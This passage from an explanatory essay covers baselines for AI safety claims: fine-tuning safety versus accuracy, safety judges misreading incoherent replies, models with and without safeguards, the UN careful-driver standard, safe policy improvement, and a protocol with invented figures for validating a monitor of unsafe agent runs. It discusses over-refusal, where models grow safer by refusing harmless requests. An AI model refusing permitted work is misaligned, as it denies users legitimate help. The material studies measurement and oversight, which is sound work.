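Conversely, a developer sometimes makes a model safer by making it less useful. Li and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to compare the safety of agents that are equally useful on harmless tasks. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for fine-tuning, in which a user trains an existing model further on a particular task.

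They fine-tuned four small open-weight models on tasks with checkable answers, then asked 1,840 harmful questions and had another model, Llama Guard 3, judge the replies. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, using the cheap method LoRA, with SafeLoRA, a variant meant to preserve safety. For SafeLoRA they picked two versions, the most accurate and the least harmful. Two of their 16 combinations of model and task show why both references matter:

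| Version | Llama 8B, school math: accuracy | Harmful replies | Qwen 8B, science: accuracy | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 45.9% | 5.1% | 23.7% | 6.8% |
| LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% | 77.7% | 5.7% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% | 75.9% | 9.7% |
| SafeLoRA, least harmful | 49.7% | 2.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% |

The most accurate SafeLoRA version clearly succeeded on school math, halving the harmful replies while losing less than a point of accuracy. The least harmful version reduced harmful replies by a further 0.7 points, which could be chance, but gave up nearly all of the benefit of fine-tuning. On science, ordinary LoRA was both more accurate and less harmful than either SafeLoRA version. A paper that reported only one of these tasks would have recommended SafeLoRA if the task was math and rejected it if the task was science.

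The same study shows why the judge also needs a baseline. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model often answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard classified 48.7% of the fine-tuned model's replies as harmful, compared with 27.0% for the unmodified model. A single letter can't help anyone commit a crime, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judge misclassified incoherent replies as harmful. They recommend always measuring how coherent the replies are. Testing the judge on a constant-response model that answers "C" to all 1,840 questions would also be useful, because every harmful verdict would be an error.

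The natural baseline for a claim about safeguards is the same model without them. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) asked companies to report a model's dangerous capabilities without safeguards and its compliance with dangerous requests once safeguards are added. They had no access to unprotected models, so they used a multiple-choice chemistry test as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70% to 75%, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of dangerous chemistry requests and o1 with less than 15%. Since the two models knew about the same amount, a lack of knowledge can't explain o1's lower compliance. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with less than 15%, but it scored only 45% on the test, so it had less dangerous knowledge to withhold.

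According to Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI had at that time published results both with and without safeguards for o1, Anthropic only without them for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only with them for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 reported both refusals of harmless requests and responses to harmful ones, which is enough to compare the model with a program that refuses everything.

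Combining these results into one number would undo much of the benefit. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, argues for reporting capability, robustness and company disclosure separately.

### A careful driver as the legal baseline

Car regulators have already written a simple baseline into law. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which take over driving for part of a trip. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. In 2022 the European Union set out a plan to make it compulsory there.

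The regulation comes from UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe. In the version in force from January 2023, an automated system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex defines "unreasonable risk" as more overall risk than a competently and carefully driven manual car would pose. The legal standard is therefore a comparison, as premise 1 requires.

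UNECE offers two models of a careful driver as guidance for deciding which collisions are preventable. The model controls a car in a simulated dangerous situation, such as another car cutting in. If the model avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable and the automated system has to avoid it too.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to react when | The other car's center is over 0.375 m from the center of its lane | A formula based on speeds and distances signals a risk |
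| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s | No separate step |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Hardest braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 6 m/s² |
| Time to reach it | 0.6 s | About 0.5 s |

Suppose the automated car is traveling at 60 km/h when a car traveling at a steady 40 km/h begins to cut in. The gap shrinks by 5.6 meters each second. Model 1 takes 1.15 seconds (0.4 + 0.75) to start braking, and the gap shrinks by 6.4 meters in that time. It shrinks by another 2.9 meters while the braking builds up and 0.7 meters at full force, for a total of 10 meters. If the gap was 12 meters when the other car first drifted toward the lane, the crash was preventable. If it was 8 meters, Model 1 would have crashed too, and the standard doesn't hold the automated system responsible.

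Model 2 can brake gently and early instead of waiting for an emergency. For cut-ins, the main text of the regulation also sets a direct requirement. Provided that the other car holds a steady, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a crash whenever

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

at the moment the other car enters the lane. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of about 4.5 meters.

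A published driver model has a large practical advantage over a human baseline, because anyone can run it on thousands of situations and get the same answer. But the standard then depends on how well the model represents people. In simulations based on 38 real near-crashes, one of two driver models generally braked later than the human drivers, so an automated car could match it and still react more slowly than ordinary people. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) shows that results also depend on how testers describe each situation in numbers, which driver model they choose and how they judge its performance.

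UNECE treats the models as a minimum and expects automated systems to avoid some crashes that a careful human driver couldn't.

### Guaranteeing no loss against the baseline

A stricter demand is proof, before anyone deploys a system, that it will do no worse than its baseline. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, call this safe policy improvement. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the baseline is the policy already in use, such as a hospital's standard way of setting drug doses. From records of the baseline at work, an algorithm has to produce a new policy that satisfies

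P(V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

V is the average total reward that a policy earns, ζ is the loss in V that the user will tolerate, and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger loss. With ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, there must be at least a 95% chance that the new policy's V is no more than 0.02 below the baseline's.

An algorithm that returns the baseline unchanged never does worse than the baseline, so a safety guarantee is informative only alongside a measure of improvement. Romain Laroche and colleagues published a well-known method in 2019 that uses this fact. It counts how often the records show each action in each situation. The new policy copies the baseline where the count is below a threshold, and the method looks for improvements only where the count is high enough.

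The price is data. Take the simplest case, in which each decision stands alone and its outcome is a number between 0 and 1. If researchers try the two policies on separate random groups of n cases, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives the size that each group needs:

n = ln(1/δ) / ζ²

If the two policies tie in the trial, n is about 7,500 cases per policy for ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, and halving ζ to 0.01 raises it to about 30,000. These samples are larger than those in an ordinary non-inferiority test because the bound holds for any pattern of outcomes.

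A sequence of decisions requires far more data than a single decision. With 1,000 situations and 10 possible actions in each, there are 10,000 combinations to learn about. Seeing each one 100 times would take a million records if they were spread evenly. They never are, because a sensible baseline rarely takes the actions it rates poorly, so the real number is higher. A chatbot faces a practically unlimited number of situations, so nobody can count its combinations this way. The guarantee also applies only to the reward as written, and only if the world keeps behaving as it did in the records. It is therefore much better suited to narrow, repetitive decisions such as dosing than to general-purpose AI.

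### A protocol for one claim

For most systems, a well-planned comparison is a more realistic standard than a proof. Suppose a company monitors its AI agents by using a general-purpose model to estimate how likely each run is to be unsafe. The company has trained a cheaper monitor and wants to claim that it catches at least as many unsafe runs with the same number of false alarms. The figures below are invented.

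1. **Baselines.** Flag everything, flag a random 5% of runs, flag the longest runs, and ask the general-purpose model the plain question. The plain question gets as many rounds of prompt tuning as the monitor got of its own settings.
2. **Test.** Use 900 unsafe and 2,000 safe runs that nobody used for training or tuning. Some safe runs should look suspicious, and people who can't see any method's output should label them all.
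3. **Measures.** On separate data, set the monitor, the length rule and the plain question to flag 5% of safe runs. The main measure is the share of unsafe runs caught. Also record false alarms on the test, time per run and the number of severe cases missed.
4. **Margin.** Before the test, set the largest acceptable loss at three percentage points. The company expects about 200 unsafe runs a year, so this means up to six more misses, which its security team has agreed to accept.
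5. **Size.** If the monitor and the plain question disagree on 10% of unsafe runs, about 870 such runs give two equally good methods an 80% chance of passing. The 900 in the test are enough.
6. **Decision.** The claim passes if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies above −3 points, the monitor clearly beats random flagging and the length rule, and it misses no more severe cases than the plain question does.

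| Method | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Flag 5% at random | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Flag the longest runs | 31% | 5.1% | 0 |
| Plain question | 87.0% | 4.9% | 0.7 |
| New monitor | 88.0% | 5.2% | 0.2 |

The monitor caught 49 unsafe runs that the plain question missed, and missed 40 that the plain question caught. Its detection rate was 1.0 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to +3.1. The monitor is therefore non-inferior and takes less than a third of the time, but the company can't claim that it catches more. If the monitor also missed three severe cases and the plain question missed four, the claim passes, although those counts are too small to show much about which is better at catching disasters.

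The company should publish the whole table, the margin and the reason for it, the prompt, the date and version of both models, and a description of every severe miss. It should also release each method's verdict on each run so others can test further baselines.

If the length rule had caught 85% of unsafe runs instead of 31%, the test would probably be leaking the labels through run length, perhaps because staged attacks take more steps than ordinary work. The company would then need to repeat the test with safe and unsafe runs of equal length before making any claim.
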